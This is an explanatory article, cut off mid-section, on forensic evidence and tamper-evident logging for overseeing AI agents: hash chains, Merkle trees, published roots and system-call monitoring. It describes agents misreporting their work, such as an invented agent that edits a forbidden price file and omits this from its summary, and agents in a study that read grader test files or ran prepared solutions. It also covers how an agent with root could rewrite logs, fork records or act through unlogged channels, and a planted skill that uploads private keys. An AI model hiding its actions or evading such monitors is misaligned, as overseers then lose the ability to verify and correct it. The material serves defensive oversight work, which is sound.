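# Traces an AI agent cannot alter as evidence of its misbehavior

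## What is a trace that the culprit cannot control?

Digital forensics is the part of forensic science that works out what happened on a computer from the traces left behind. A trace is any lasting effect of an action on a computer system from which someone can later infer the action, such as a changed file, a new line in a log, or a copy of a message on somebody else's server. Pollitt, Casey and colleagues (2018), in *A Framework for Harmonizing Forensic Science Practices and Digital/Multimedia Evidence*, define a trace more generally as any modification that results from an event and that someone can observe afterwards. They point out that an absence can also count. If a log normally gets a line every minute, a gap from 14:00 to 14:20 is a trace.

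Investigators prefer traces that the culprit did not write and could not change, and people who oversee AI agents want to use such traces too. An agent is an AI model that acts in steps by running commands or using other tools. It writes a lot about its own work, and what it writes may be mistaken or misleading. The agent intrusions of July 2026 made the need for other evidence real. Whether a record qualifies depends on who had permission to write or change it, which is easiest to see in a small invented example.

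### One edit and five records

Suppose a company asks an agent to repair a billing program that fails its tests, and tells it not to change the price file. The agent works in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment meant to keep it away from other systems. It can run commands on one Linux machine and send files to one test server. At 14:05 it edits the price file, changing one price. The tests pass, and at 14:07 it uploads the program and its files to the test server. In its final message, the agent reports that it fixed a bug but doesn't mention the price change.

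The company can look first at the transcript, the record of the agent's run. It contains the agent's messages, its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers), and its tool calls (requests to run a command or use a service, along with the results). The agent writes the messages and the chain of thought, but the transcript is saved by the harness, the software that passes the model's requests to the machine and returns the results. So the transcript includes both the agent's own account of its conduct and a copy, made by other software, of the commands it sent. Here, one of the tool calls contains the edit that the closing message omits.

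Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents from the company that makes the Claude models, draws a similar line between transcript and outcome: an agent may announce that it has booked a flight, but what counts is whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. (The guide also gives "trace" as another name for the transcript, a common habit among engineers. In the forensic sense a transcript is one trace among many.)

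The price file has timestamps. GNU's *File timestamps*, documentation for the basic tools found on most Linux systems, lists three standard ones: the last read, the last write, and the last change to information about the file, such as its permissions. The system normally sets all three, but a user can also set the read and write times directly.

Another candidate is the kernel's event log. The kernel is the core of an operating system, and programs must go through it to use files, processes and the network, so it is a good place to monitor them. SUSE's *Understanding Linux audit* describes an arrangement in which part of the kernel intercepts programs' requests and records the relevant ones, and a separate background program writes the entries to disk. The log is selective, so the company gets an entry about the price file only if somebody wrote a suitable rule beforehand.

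A backup doesn't require anyone to predict which file will matter. Another machine copies the folder every night, so Monday's copy has the old price and Tuesday's has the new one. Examiners in the dispute between the World Anti-Doping Agency and its Russian counterpart likewise recovered old copies of databases and compared them with later versions to look for rows that someone had added, deleted or altered (Vanini, Hargreaves and Breitinger, 2024, *Evaluating tamper resistance of digital forensic artifacts during event reconstruction*).

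The fifth record is the network log. For each connection, a router between the sandbox and the test server logs the two addresses, the duration and the amount of data, but not the contents. The company learns that the machine sent three megabytes to the test server at 14:07, which is consistent with the story but doesn't prove anything about prices.

An investigator needs to establish who has write access to each record, meaning who can create, change or delete it. Read access also matters, because a culprit who can read a record can adjust its story to match.

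| Record | Who writes it | Who can change it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The harness; the agent supplies the messages and chain of thought | Anyone with write access to the place where the harness saves it, which may include the agent | The developers; the agent, during its run |
| File timestamp | The operating system | The file's owner, for the times of last read and last write | Anyone who can list the folder, including the agent |
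| Kernel event log | The kernel and a background program | The administrator account, called root on Linux | Root, and any group that root admits |
| Backup | A backup program on another machine | The backup administrators, and anyone who holds a key to the backup store | The same people |
| Network log | The router and the machine that collects its reports | The network administrators | The network administrators |

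An external record is one that a system writes and keeps where the agent has no write access. In this example, the network log is external, and so is the backup, unless someone left a key to the backup store inside the sandbox. The agent can edit the transcript if the harness saves it on the machine where the agent runs commands, under the same account, but not if the harness runs elsewhere.

### Control comes in degrees

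Vanini and colleagues treat control over a trace as a matter of degree. They score a source of evidence on seven factors: whether the user can see it, whether the user has permission to change it, whether software that could edit it is on the machine, whether there are signs that someone opened it, whether it is encrypted, how awkward its file format is, and how regularly it is organized. Each factor gets a 1, 2 or 3, where 3 means the greatest worry about tampering. They don't add up the scores, because a 3 for visibility is not equivalent to a 3 for permissions.

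The same record can score very differently on different machines. Vanini and colleagues give a Windows log of newly attached devices the worst score for visibility, permissions and editing software when the user is also the machine's administrator, but the best score for all three on a corporate machine where the user is not. The log is plain text in both cases.

They also insist that examiners judge permissions for a particular user, and judge them again if there are signs that the user gained extra powers. Of their points, this one applies most directly to agents. In the invented case, the agent starts with an ordinary account and cannot touch the kernel's event log. If it gained root at 14:10, it could alter the entry about its 14:05 edit, which is already on disk. A record is therefore safe only if the culprit lacks permission to alter it from the moment it is written until someone copies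 it elsewhere. Ubuntu's manual for the Linux audit system describes a partial defense, a mode that blocks and logs any attempt to change the audit configuration until the machine restarts. This mode protects the rules about what to log, but root can still alter the finished log files.

Some of the seven factors are probably less informative about an agent than about a person. A hidden folder or a missing editing program hinders a casual user who works by clicking, but an agent works through commands and can write programs. Vanini and colleagues concede that their simple tables suit cases without highly advanced attackers, and that harder cases need finer scoring, for instance of advanced command-line use. For agents, permissions and physical separation seem to be the factors to rely on.

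A culprit can also control a record without editing it, by controlling the clock that supplies its timestamps. Casey (2002), in *Error, Uncertainty, and Loss in Digital Evidence*, describes a 1995 murder case in which the suspect's alibi depended on when a network device at his workplace was last configured. The device had no clock and took the time from a separate computer, which the suspect fully controlled. Investigators believed he had fabricated the record days after the killing, but they had not seized the computer in their first search, so nobody could establish whether he had. He was convicted, and the alibi was never confirmed.

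### Integrity, completeness, time and authorship

A record may be good evidence on one point and poor evidence on another. Four points need separating.

A record has integrity if its contents have not changed since they were written, and it is complete if nothing that should be in it is missing. Records often have one property without the other, though people tend to confuse them. Casey, who investigated intrusions at Yale University, checked the university's router logs for two fifteen-minute windows in April 2002. In the quiet one, at 5:00 a.m., the collecting machine received 199,830 entries and lost none. In the busy one, at 6:30 p.m., it received 206,760 and lost 179,520, or about 46% of the total, because a device that limited traffic kept them from reaching the collector. Nobody had tampered with the logs, and every entry that arrived could have been unaltered, but the record was still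 incomplete.

Casey could at least count the lost reports, because the router numbers them and the collector can detect which numbers are missing. A log without numbering may have gaps of unknown size. The kernel's event log can also lose entries. When they arrive faster than the machine can handle them, the default that SUSE describes is to issue a warning and keep running. A stricter setting halts the machine, which most businesses would presumably rather avoid.

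The recorded time of an event depends on a clock, which can be wrong. Casey found that five of 355 computers on a university network were more than a year slow. Even when the clock is correct, a timestamp can be misread. In later lecture slides, *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, Casey separates the observation that a file's creation timestamp is 2 December 2024 from the interpretation that someone created the file on that day. Windows sometimes automatically gives new content an old file's timestamps, and examiners have mistaken the result for backdating.

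Who caused the event is usually the hardest of the four. The kernel's event log ties each process to a user account, not to a person or an agent. If the company's agent runs under the account of the developer who launched it, the entry for 14:05 carries the developer's name. Casey describes a defaced website whose administrator, based on a single login log, blamed the one person logged in to the server at the time, who had nothing to do with it. Other logs on the same server pointed to a shared apartment, and interviews there led to the vandal.

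The five records differ in what they show. The backup is strong evidence that the price changed, but it narrows the time only to a day. The kernel's event log gives the minute and the account. Only the transcript ties the edit to the agent in particular, because it includes the tool call.

### Casey's scale of certainty

Casey wanted examiners to state how far they trusted each piece of digital evidence. He considered calculating this level of trust but gave up because tampering is unpredictable and nobody knows how the separate uncertainties combine. Instead, he proposed a scale like the ones meteorologists use for wind and tornadoes. Evidence ranks higher on the scale when its source is harder to tamper with and when independent sources agree.

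| Level | What the evidence is like | How an examiner should qualify it |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | It contradicts known facts | Erroneous or incorrect |
| C1 | It is highly questionable, for example because log entries are missing or there are signs of tampering | Highly uncertain |
| C2 | It comes from one source only, with no protection against tampering | Somewhat uncertain |
| C3 | Its sources are harder to tamper with, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies | Possible |
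| C4 | Its source has protection against tampering, or several independent unprotected sources agree | Probable |
| C5 | Several independent sources agree and all have protection, though small uncertainties remain, such as clock error or lost data | Almost certain |
| C6 | It is tamper-proof and beyond question | Certain |

Casey's examples help place the five records. He put the alibi timestamp from the murder case at C2 because the suspect could easily have falsified it, and the price file's time of last write belongs there too. He put Unix login records at C3 because changing them takes root access. The kernel's event log also belongs at C3, as long as the agent lacks root. He gave a cryptographically signed log entry C4. A backup on a machine the agent cannot write to seems to deserve about the same, as does a transcript that the harness keeps elsewhere, but a transcript on the agent's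 own machine drops to C2. The network log belongs at C4, the level Casey gave router logs in a real intrusion despite heavy data loss.

If the backup, the network log and an externally kept transcript all agree, the company is at C5. The file's timestamp and the kernel's event log hardly count as independent evidence against a culprit with root on the agent's machine, because both are stored there and the culprit could alter both. In the intrusion just mentioned, the intruder had root, and Casey rated the evidence on the machine between C1 and C3. One log entry about a file transfer had a time that conflicted with the entries around it, and he marked it as possibly fabricated. The router's log then showed what looked like the same transfer, so the entry was apparently right about the event and wrong about the time. Nobody could have learned this from the machine alone.

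An examiner can assign the levels only after the event, because they depend on what the culprit did. If the agent turned out to have gained root, all the placements above would need revising. The levels also apply to data, not to the conclusions an examiner draws from it. A protected transcript is good evidence that the agent wrote "the bug is fixed", but it doesn't show that the agent was being honest. Conclusions also vary a good deal between examiners. *Adding transparency to uncertainty* (Sunde and Franqueira, 2023) reports an experiment in which practitioners analyzed the same evidence file, and some concluded that the suspect was responsible for a crime while others concluded that he had done nothing criminal. The paper's remedy includes rating the source and its information separately, then taking the lower rating. This seems right for something like the router log, where a high rating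 for protection could otherwise hide the fact that half the information is missing.

Casey wrote in 2002 that no source of digital evidence reached C6, the top level of his certainty scale, and that such a source was inconceivable at the time. In later slides, he asks examiners to judge the evidence against each competing hypothesis, and he loosens C6 to include evidence that is tamper-proof "or tamper evident". A culprit may still be able to damage a tamper-evident record, but others can detect the damage.

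## What can a tamper-evident log prove?

A tamper-evident log is built so that nobody can alter an old entry and pass off the result as the original.

Tamper-evident logs are older than computers. To prove when they had an idea, scientists write dated entries in a notebook with numbered, sewn-in pages, leave no page blank, and ask a notary to stamp the notebook from time to time. Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, looked for an equivalent for digital files, which people can edit without leaving a mark on the disk. Most recent proposals for logging AI agents' actions build on their solution.

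### A chain of hashes

A tamper-evident log is built with hashes, which are short fingerprints of data. The same data always give the same hash, a change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly find other data with the same hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into a 32-byte hash.

In a hash chain, the recorder computes each new hash from the previous hash and the new entry together:

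h_i = H(h_(i−1) ‖ entry_i)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ means joining two pieces of data end to end, and h_0 is a fixed starting value such as a row of zeros. Take the invented agent that changed a price file at 14:05, and suppose its log has three entries. Someone later rewrites the second one to hide the edit. (The hashes are made up and shortened to four characters.)

| Entry | Hash in the original log | Hash after the rewrite |
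|---|---|---|
| 1. 14:02, ran the tests | h_1 = 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2. 14:05, edited the price file | h_2 = a90b | 3f58 |
| 3. 14:07, uploaded the program | h_3 = 41d2 | c6e7 |

The third entry has the same text in both versions, but its hash differs because it is computed from h_2. If the culprit changes the second entry and leaves the old hashes in place, that entry no longer matches its recorded hash, a90b. Replacing a90b with 3f58 only moves the mismatch to the third entry. With a thousand later entries, the culprit would have to recompute a thousand later hashes.

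Rebuilding a chained log after altering it is easy. *AuditWeave* (2026), which describes a logging library for AI-assisted work, reports a rate of about 44,600 chained entries a second on one processor core, so rebuilding a thousand would take a few hundredths of a second. A culprit who controls the whole log can therefore rewrite it from the second entry onward and produce a chain that passes every check.

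Haber and Stornetta faced the same problem with a dishonest time-stamping service. In their scheme, clients send the service hashes of their documents, and it returns numbered, signed certificates, each containing data from the one before. Anyone who doubts a certificate can ask the next client for theirs, then the client after that. They concluded that the only remaining fraud is to prepare a fake chain of certificates long enough to exhaust the most suspicious challenger.

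The remedy is to store the latest hash where the culprit cannot reach it. If the company had sent 41d2 to an outsider at 14:08, the outsider could recompute the rewritten chain, get c6e7 instead, and know that something had changed. A single hash covers every entry before it. Surety has run such a chain since 1995 and prints its current hash in the *New York Times*, according to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020). Bayer, Haber and Stornetta favored newspapers in *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) because libraries in many places keep them on microfilm, and a forger would have to alter all the copies.

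A published hash also exposes a cruder trick, in which an intruder restores a device to an earlier state. MITRE's *Logs can be manipulated on the device*, an entry in a catalog of threats to embedded devices, mentions this trick. The restored log has a valid chain, but it ends before the latest published hash.

Haber and Stornetta imagined a company that stamps all its documents on the day it creates them. By the time anyone learns which few are incriminating, it is too late to alter them without detection. The same is true of an agent's log if the company publishes hashes routinely, without waiting for a dispute.

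Publication protects only the entries made before it. If the company publishes on the hour, a culprit has until 15:00 to alter an entry made at 14:05. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) estimates the cost of shortening this window. Its system records an agent's actions in batches and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many unrelated computers hold. For an agent that takes one action a second, batches of 100 leave a window of 100 seconds and would cost about $2.30 per 100,000 actions. Batches of ten would shorten the window to ten seconds and cost about $23. These are projections for a cheap secondary network, based on 100 test transactions. On the main Ethereum blockchain, batches of 100 would cost $6,885 for the same number of actions.

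### Trees and short proofs

Checking a single entry in a chain is awkward for an auditor. To show that entry 2 belongs to a chain with a known final hash, the company must supply the hash before it and every entry after it. Bayer and colleagues proposed arranging the hashes in a tree instead, a structure the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had used earlier for another purpose.

With eight entries, the recorder first hashes each one, giving H1 to H8. It then hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one hash remains, called the root:

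```
                     root
               /              \
          H1234                H5678
         /     \              /     \
      H12       H34        H56       H78
     /   \     /   \      /   \     /   \
    H1   H2   H3   H4    H5   H6   H7   H8
```

The root depends on all eight entries, so the company can publish it just like the last hash of a chain. Suppose an auditor has the root and wants to check entry 3. The company sends the entry and three hashes: H4, H12 and H5678. The auditor then takes four steps:

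1. Hash the entry to get H3.
2. Hash H3 and H4 together to get H34.
3. Hash H12 and H34 together to get H1234.
4. Hash H1234 and H5678 together, and compare the result with the published root.

If the two match, entry 3 was in the log when the company published the root. This is called a proof of inclusion, and it doesn't reveal the contents of the other seven entries to the auditor.

Each doubling of the log adds only one hash to the proof. For n entries, a proof needs about log2(n) hashes, so a log with about a million entries (2 to the power of 20) needs 20, or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes. Zhang (2026), in *Right to History*, measured this on a log of agent actions: four hashes at ten entries, and 14 hashes, or 448 bytes, at 10,000. At larger sizes the advantage over a chain becomes enormous. In 2009, Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, compared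 the two on a log of 80 million events. A chain would need an average of 40 million hashes, about 800 megabytes, to prove that it contained a randomly chosen event. Their tree needed about three kilobytes. (That is more than the bare minimum, partly because their proofs also include a path to the newest event.)

A proof of consistency shows that a newer version of the log contains everything in an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H1234, when the log had four entries. The log now has eight, and the company sends the new root along with H5678. The auditor hashes H1234 together with H5678. If the result equals the new root, the first four entries have not changed.

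The check takes slightly more work when the old log ends partway through a branch. If the old log had three entries, its root was the hash of H12 and H3 together. The company sends H12, H3, H4 and H5678. The auditor rebuilds the old root from the first two hashes and the new root from all four. Since H12 and H3 go into both roots, both versions must begin with the same three entries.

Chains remain useful alongside trees. Bayer and colleagues still preferred a chain for records whose exact sequence matters, such as a laboratory notebook, and suggested combining the two. A company could chain its own records and send the final hash for each period to a shared tree, whose root many people would see.

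### Entries made before a break-in

Anyone who takes over the machine can alter the entries written since the last publication. In the billing example, an agent that gained root at 14:10 could alter the 14:05 entry. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect such entries even when they stay on the machine. Cryptographers call this protection forward security.

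The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A_0, with a trusted machine elsewhere, which it contacts only now and then. For each entry, the logging machine does three things:

1. It adds the entry to a hash chain and uses its current key, A_j, to compute a seal over the latest hash. Nobody can compute the seal without the key.
2. It hashes the key to get the next one: A_(j+1) = H(A_j).
3. It erases A_j for good.

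Hashing works in only one direction. An agent that seizes the machine at 14:10 finds the current key but cannot work backward to the key that sealed the 14:05 entry, so it cannot forge a replacement. It can still delete the entry. However, the trusted machine knows A_0, can derive every later key from it, and will notice the missing entry when it next sees the log. The logging machine also ends each log with a sealed closing entry, so that nobody can cut the log short and forge an earlier ending. (A crash would presumably leave a log without an ending too, so a missing one doesn't prove foul play.)

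Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that an intruder who takes over a machine controls what it logs from then on, and that no method of sealing can prevent this. They add that the intruder might log a phony attack hours after the real, unlogged one. A clean log therefore cannot prove that the machine was still uncompromised at a given time. The scheme also depends on the machine erasing its old keys and on the intruder gaining access only after logging begins. An agent that already had root when logging began could copy the initial key, A_0, and forge the entire log.

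They also point out that a machine with a fast, reliable connection doesn't need any of this, because it can send each entry away as it writes it. Agents usually run on such machines, so sending entries away immediately seems the better first choice, with forward security protecting entries that are still waiting to be sent.

Two refinements reduce the trust placed in the second machine. In Schneier and Kelsey's basic scheme, the trusted machine holds the secret and so could forge entries. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) lets the public check entries without being able to forge them. Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines write each other's latest hashes into their own logs. To rewrite its own log, a compromised machine would then have to deal with copies of its old hashes in logs it does not control.

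### Logs that many people check

A dishonest log keeper could also keep two versions of the log. The company could show its auditor a version with the price edit and its customers a version without it. Each version would have a valid tree and root, so neither the auditor nor the customers would find anything wrong by checking their own copy. They would discover the fraud only by comparing roots.

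Crosby and Wallach designed their system around such comparisons and assume that the log keeper is completely untrustworthy. Clients who add an event get a signed root in return and immediately pass it to auditors, who demand proofs that the roots they collect are consistent. At least one auditor must be honest, and every root must have some chance of being audited. If the log keeper knows that nobody will ever check a particular root, it can tamper freely with the entries under it, even if the cryptography is sound. Tamper evidence therefore depends on people who have a reason to keep auditing.

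The best-known system of this kind protects the web. A browser accepts a site as the real site of a bank because an organization called a certification authority has issued a certificate for that name. An authority that makes a mistake, or suffers a break-in, may issue one to an impostor. Certificate Transparency requires public logs of certificates, built as Merkle trees, which anyone can inspect. The current specification, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, lets the public audit both the authorities and the logs. When a log accepts a certificate, it issues a signed timestamp, and whoever holds that timestamp can later demand a proof of inclusion. If the log can't supply one, the IETF's 2021 draft of the standard counts the failure as evidence of incorrect operation. (The IETF, or Internet Engineering Task Force, writes the internet's technical standards.)

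These logs now cover billions of certificates, as Zhang notes, so scale is no obstacle. But a log can work correctly and still contain a fraudulent certificate, because its purpose is to let the bank see the certificate and object to it.

### Measured systems for AI agents

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested how much each layer of protection adds. They generated a log of 10,000 agent actions, tampered with it in four ways at ten positions, and ran their checker on the result. In the table, "fork" means keeping a second version.

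| Kind of tampering | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | Chain, trees and published roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The 90% means that the checker caught changes at nine of ten positions. It missed the last entry because no later entry stores a hash that could expose the change. It raised no false alarms. The bottom row is the most useful because it confirms by experiment that nothing inside a log can reveal a fork. These results come from single runs on artificial data, and mostly confirm that the mathematics works as designed.

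Tamper-evident logging would hardly slow an agent down, because a call to a language model typically takes tens or hundreds of milliseconds and recording an action takes far less. The full system took a median of about 48 microseconds per action, compared with 20 for a plain log, and stored 512 bytes instead of 272. A replay of five real runs by SWE-agent, a research system for programming tasks, showed the same pattern, though with only 38 actions in all. In *AuditWeave*, chained recording was 93 times slower than plain recording, but the plain version only appended items to a list in memory, which takes almost no time. Zhang's system, which writes each action to disk and updates a tree, had median times of up to 1.3 milliseconds.

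Few agent systems keep tamper-evident logs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) grades integrity on a scale that runs from none to append-only, hash-chained and signed, and found tamper-evident or cryptographic protection in only two of the approaches it surveyed. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. Three kept an append-only log written by the framework itself, and the other thirteen kept no such log. A language model made these judgments from the source code, and a model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen.

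### False entries in an intact log

A hash chain shows that an entry has not changed since the recorder hashed it, but not that the entry was true at that moment. Dai and colleagues tested this with aider, a programming agent. They added a hash chain to the record that its harness keeps, then made the harness falsify the record. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The chain passed its check in all 28 runs because the harness had hashed exactly what it wrote. Signatures by the same harness would have passed too, so even the top grade on the *Auditable Agents* scale is little evidence that a record is true.

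Zhang's recorder has a similar limitation by design. The agent runs each command itself and reports the result. The recorder checks that the report has the right format and adds it to the tree, but doesn't check whether the output is real. An agent that lied about a test result would get a valid proof of inclusion for the lie. Zhang also assumes that the agent lacks root, because an agent with root could stop the recorder and rebuild the whole tree.

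The recorded time can be false as well. If a root appears in Tuesday's newspaper, the entries under it existed by Tuesday, whatever their timestamps. A culprit who controls the clock, like the suspect in the 1995 murder case, could still write a wrong time in a new entry, but could not insert that entry among those covered by a hash that others already hold. As Haber and Stornetta observe, any amount of time can pass between the creation of a document and its time-stamp, so a stamp shows that nobody backdated the document but not that it was new. To show that an entry is no older than a certain moment, the recorder must include in it something nobody could have predicted before then, such as the latest hash from a busy public log.

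All of this assumes that the hash function remains secure. If someone finds a practical way to make two documents with the same hash, every old proof that relies on the function becomes doubtful. Bayer and colleagues propose stamping the document and its old certificate together using a newer function while the old one is still sound. They correct the 1991 paper's mistaken suggestion that stamping the certificate alone is enough.

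### Missing entries

Omissions are harder to deal with than false entries, because an omitted action leaves no entry to examine. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that completeness was not a goal of their system. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no log can guarantee completeness if it relies only on entries from the party under audit.

The proof compares two possible histories. In the first, an agent sends two emails, both with a person's approval, and logs them. In the second, it also sends a third email without approval, which it doesn't log. The two logs are identical, and so are their hashes, signatures and published roots. An auditor who reads only the log can't tell which history occurred, and so can't conclude that every email had approval. Publishing the root every second wouldn't help, because the agent never logged the third email.

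According to Zhao's result, one authenticated email and a complete list of approvals that does not cover it are enough for an auditor to refute the claim that every email was approved. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs a record from another source that would have shown any unapproved email.

In Zhao's invented case, an agent's signed and chained log passes its check and contains three emails with attachments sent outside the firm, but the mail gateway recorded four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log didn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao leaves the question open until another record, such as the gateway's note of which program connected, identifies the sender. That caution seems right, because the mismatch shows that the log is an incomplete record of the account and where the auditor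 should look, but not that the agent misbehaved.

Omissions also happen without bad intent. Dai and colleagues ran SWE-agent exactly as its developers released it, and in 19 of 28 runs its record omitted tool calls the model had made. The harness accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. It did the same with some calls that had unacceptable arguments. The resulting records looked complete and orderly, and a hash chain over them would have been valid.

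### Numbers, gaps and unlogged channels

Sequence numbers reveal some omissions, as they did with Casey's router reports. If a mail gateway numbers the emails it handles and the log contains numbers 1, 2 and 4, an auditor can tell that email 3 is missing. A hash chain prevents anyone from renumbering the entries later without being detected.

The component that handles the action has to assign the sequence number, before the entry reaches anyone who might drop it. If an agent's harness numbers entries as it writes them, it can skip an action and still produce an unbroken 1, 2, 3. Even with correct numbering, if the latest entry is number 58 and it is dropped, no gap appears until entry 59 arrives. A regular "still running" entry or a final count reduces this uncertainty. The Agent Flight Recorder chains the roots of its batches, which reveals when a whole batch is missing but not when an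 action was never included in a batch.

Numbering also works only on channels that somebody logs. If the gateway numbers all emails but nothing records uploads to websites, an agent could upload the price file without leaving a gap in the email numbers. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a separate counter for each channel, but accepts that an unlogged channel leaves no gap to find. So nobody can call a log complete without a list of all the ways the agent can act and some reason to believe that nothing is missing from it.

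Certificate Transparency aims to make logs complete by having browsers eventually refuse any certificate that doesn't appear in one. An unlogged certificate would then be useless, which would give authorities a strong reason to log everything. For an agent, an equivalent gateway would send an email or release a payment only after receiving proof that the action is in the log. This should work for actions that have to pass through such a gateway, but not for an edit to a local file, which takes effect without anyone's acceptance.

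A second record, written by something other than the agent's harness, can also reveal what the harness's record is missing. Dai and colleagues kept a ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and compared the two records. Items found only in the ledger had been omitted from the harness's record, and items found only in the harness's record had been fabricated. With all the rules fixed beforehand, they tested the comparison on runs driven by a model they had not used before. It caught 64 of 66 deliberate alterations and raised no alarm on 84 clean records. They also discovered SWE-agent's missing tool calls this way.

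## What can a computer record about an agent without the agent's help?

Dai and colleagues' ledger records what passes between a harness and a model. It would contain an agent's command to run the tests, but not which files the tests opened or which servers they contacted. That information exists only on the machine where the command ran, or on the network around it. Some of it survives in data that programs save for other purposes, but the rest is recorded only if somebody set up a monitor beforehand.

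### Traces on an ordinary machine

OpenClaw is a popular open-source assistant that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. It uses a language model to decide what to do, and can send emails, manage calendars, edit files and run shell commands. In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) report what they believe is the first forensic study of such an assistant.

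The researchers first read OpenClaw's source code to learn where it stores data. Then they installed it on a virtual machine running Debian Linux and performed a series of actions, from setup to ordinary requests, saving an image of the whole disk after each one. They compared each image with the one before to see which files the action had created, deleted, renamed or changed. They filtered out the system's background activity, opened the remaining files and checked the contents against what they had typed in.

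Almost everything was in one hidden folder in the user's home directory. The most informative files are the session transcripts, which hold the messages, each tool call with its result, and any reasoning the model's provider returned. For several leading models, that reasoning consists of a summary of the chain of thought and an encrypted block that an examiner cannot read.

Gruber and Hilgert sort the traces into five groups, which they call planes: how the agent reasons, what it is and may do, what it knows, whom it communicates with, and what it did. They checked the scheme against published lists of traces from two other systems, and all the traces fitted. The planes for reasoning and action were practically empty for ChatGPT's phone app, as expected of a program that only chats. They were also empty for AutoGen, Microsoft's framework for teams of agents, partly because Walker, Gharaibeh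 and colleagues, who had examined it earlier, had not looked for such traces. Their paper, *Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (2024), reports strong signs on the disk and the network that somebody had used AutoGen, but little outside the computer's memory that would tie a given output to a person or an agent.

If the agent itself is the suspect, whether it has write access to a trace matters more than which of the five planes the trace belongs to. Gruber and Hilgert list where the traces are stored, so the traces can be sorted by write access for a standard installation, where the agent's commands run under the user's account.

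| Trace | Who normally writes it | Could the agent change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory notes, user profile, description of the agent's persona | The agent and the user | Yes, as part of its ordinary work |
| Scheduled jobs | OpenClaw, at the agent's request | Yes, by asking for a new job |
| Session transcripts, job histories, runtime logs | OpenClaw | Yes, because the account that owns them also runs the agent's commands |
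| Settings, their backups, login credentials | OpenClaw and the user | Yes, for the same reason |

So none of these is an external record. OpenClaw can instead run commands in a restricted container, which should put most of what the last two rows list out of the agent's reach, but the user has to choose this option.

Comparing the files with each other can still help reveal tampering. OpenClaw records the start and end of each tool call in both its runtime log and the transcript, so Gruber and Hilgert treat a call that appears only in the log as a possible sign that someone edited the transcript. The comparison has to happen quickly because OpenClaw deletes logs more than 24 hours old whenever it starts up.

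The same action does not always leave the same traces. In tests, when asked for a reminder, OpenClaw sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes added a line to a file of recurring tasks. The model's choice depends on chance, the current contents of its memory files, and what outside services return. Folder layouts, settings and credential files stayed the same from run to run, while the sequence of tools, the reasoning and the agent's own notes varied. Examiners usually learn what traces a program leaves by repeating an action in the laboratory, but an agent may leave different traces each time, so the absence of a scheduled job doesn't show that nobody asked for a reminder.

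*Soei* (2026) describes the session logs of coding agents as vendor-specific, incomplete, and liable to change format without notice. An investigator would therefore want a record that doesn't depend on the agent's software. *FALC* (2026), a model of forensics for AI systems, suggests looking at the tools an AI uses, which can leave their own network traces and log entries in addition to the results they return.

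### One command, many system calls

A system call is a request from a program to the kernel, for instance to open a file, start another program or connect to an address. The agent's harness has to make system calls, and so do any script the agent has just written and any program that script starts.

A system-level record is much more detailed than an agent's transcript. In *AgentSpy*, Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) ran agents inside small virtual machines and recorded the system calls and network traffic of every process the agents started. In one run, the agent had to find fabricated references in a bibliography. Its transcript contains a single piece of code that looks up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The system-level record shows 35 connections to Crossref from that step.

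The difference matters more when a script is hostile. Bühler and colleagues give the example of a skill (a package of instructions and scripts for agents) with a hidden addition that uploads the user's private keys. The transcript shows one command that finished successfully. The system calls show a program opening a private key and then connecting to a server unrelated to the task.

The researchers also examined runs that had passed every test. Three models each attempted 77 tasks three times, and for 88 combinations of task and model, all three runs passed. Two of the researchers manually reviewed the system-level summaries of these runs. In 16 of the 88 combinations (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as exploring the machine or contacting an irrelevant service. In six, all with the same model, the agent had read the test files used to grade it. In two,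 it had run the benchmark's prepared solution instead of working out the answer. The test results alone showed none of this. The 18% is not a rate of misconduct, since it includes things like a web search that the task didn't call for.

Bühler and colleagues tested automatic rules for catching attacks by planting five kinds of malicious script in skills. The agent carried out the planted behavior in 18 runs. The rules, which flag actions such as reading credentials or contacting unlisted servers, caught 14 of the 18 and raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs. All four misses involved the same script, which changed a setting inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work. The change would do harm only if a later action relied on it. Coding agents routinely write to that folder, so no general rule about system calls would have distinguished this change from normal work.

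### From events to a graph

A list of system calls shows what happened, but the investigator has to work out how one event led to another. A provenance graph makes those links explicit. Its nodes are processes, files and network connections, and each edge is a timestamped event through which one node could have affected another.

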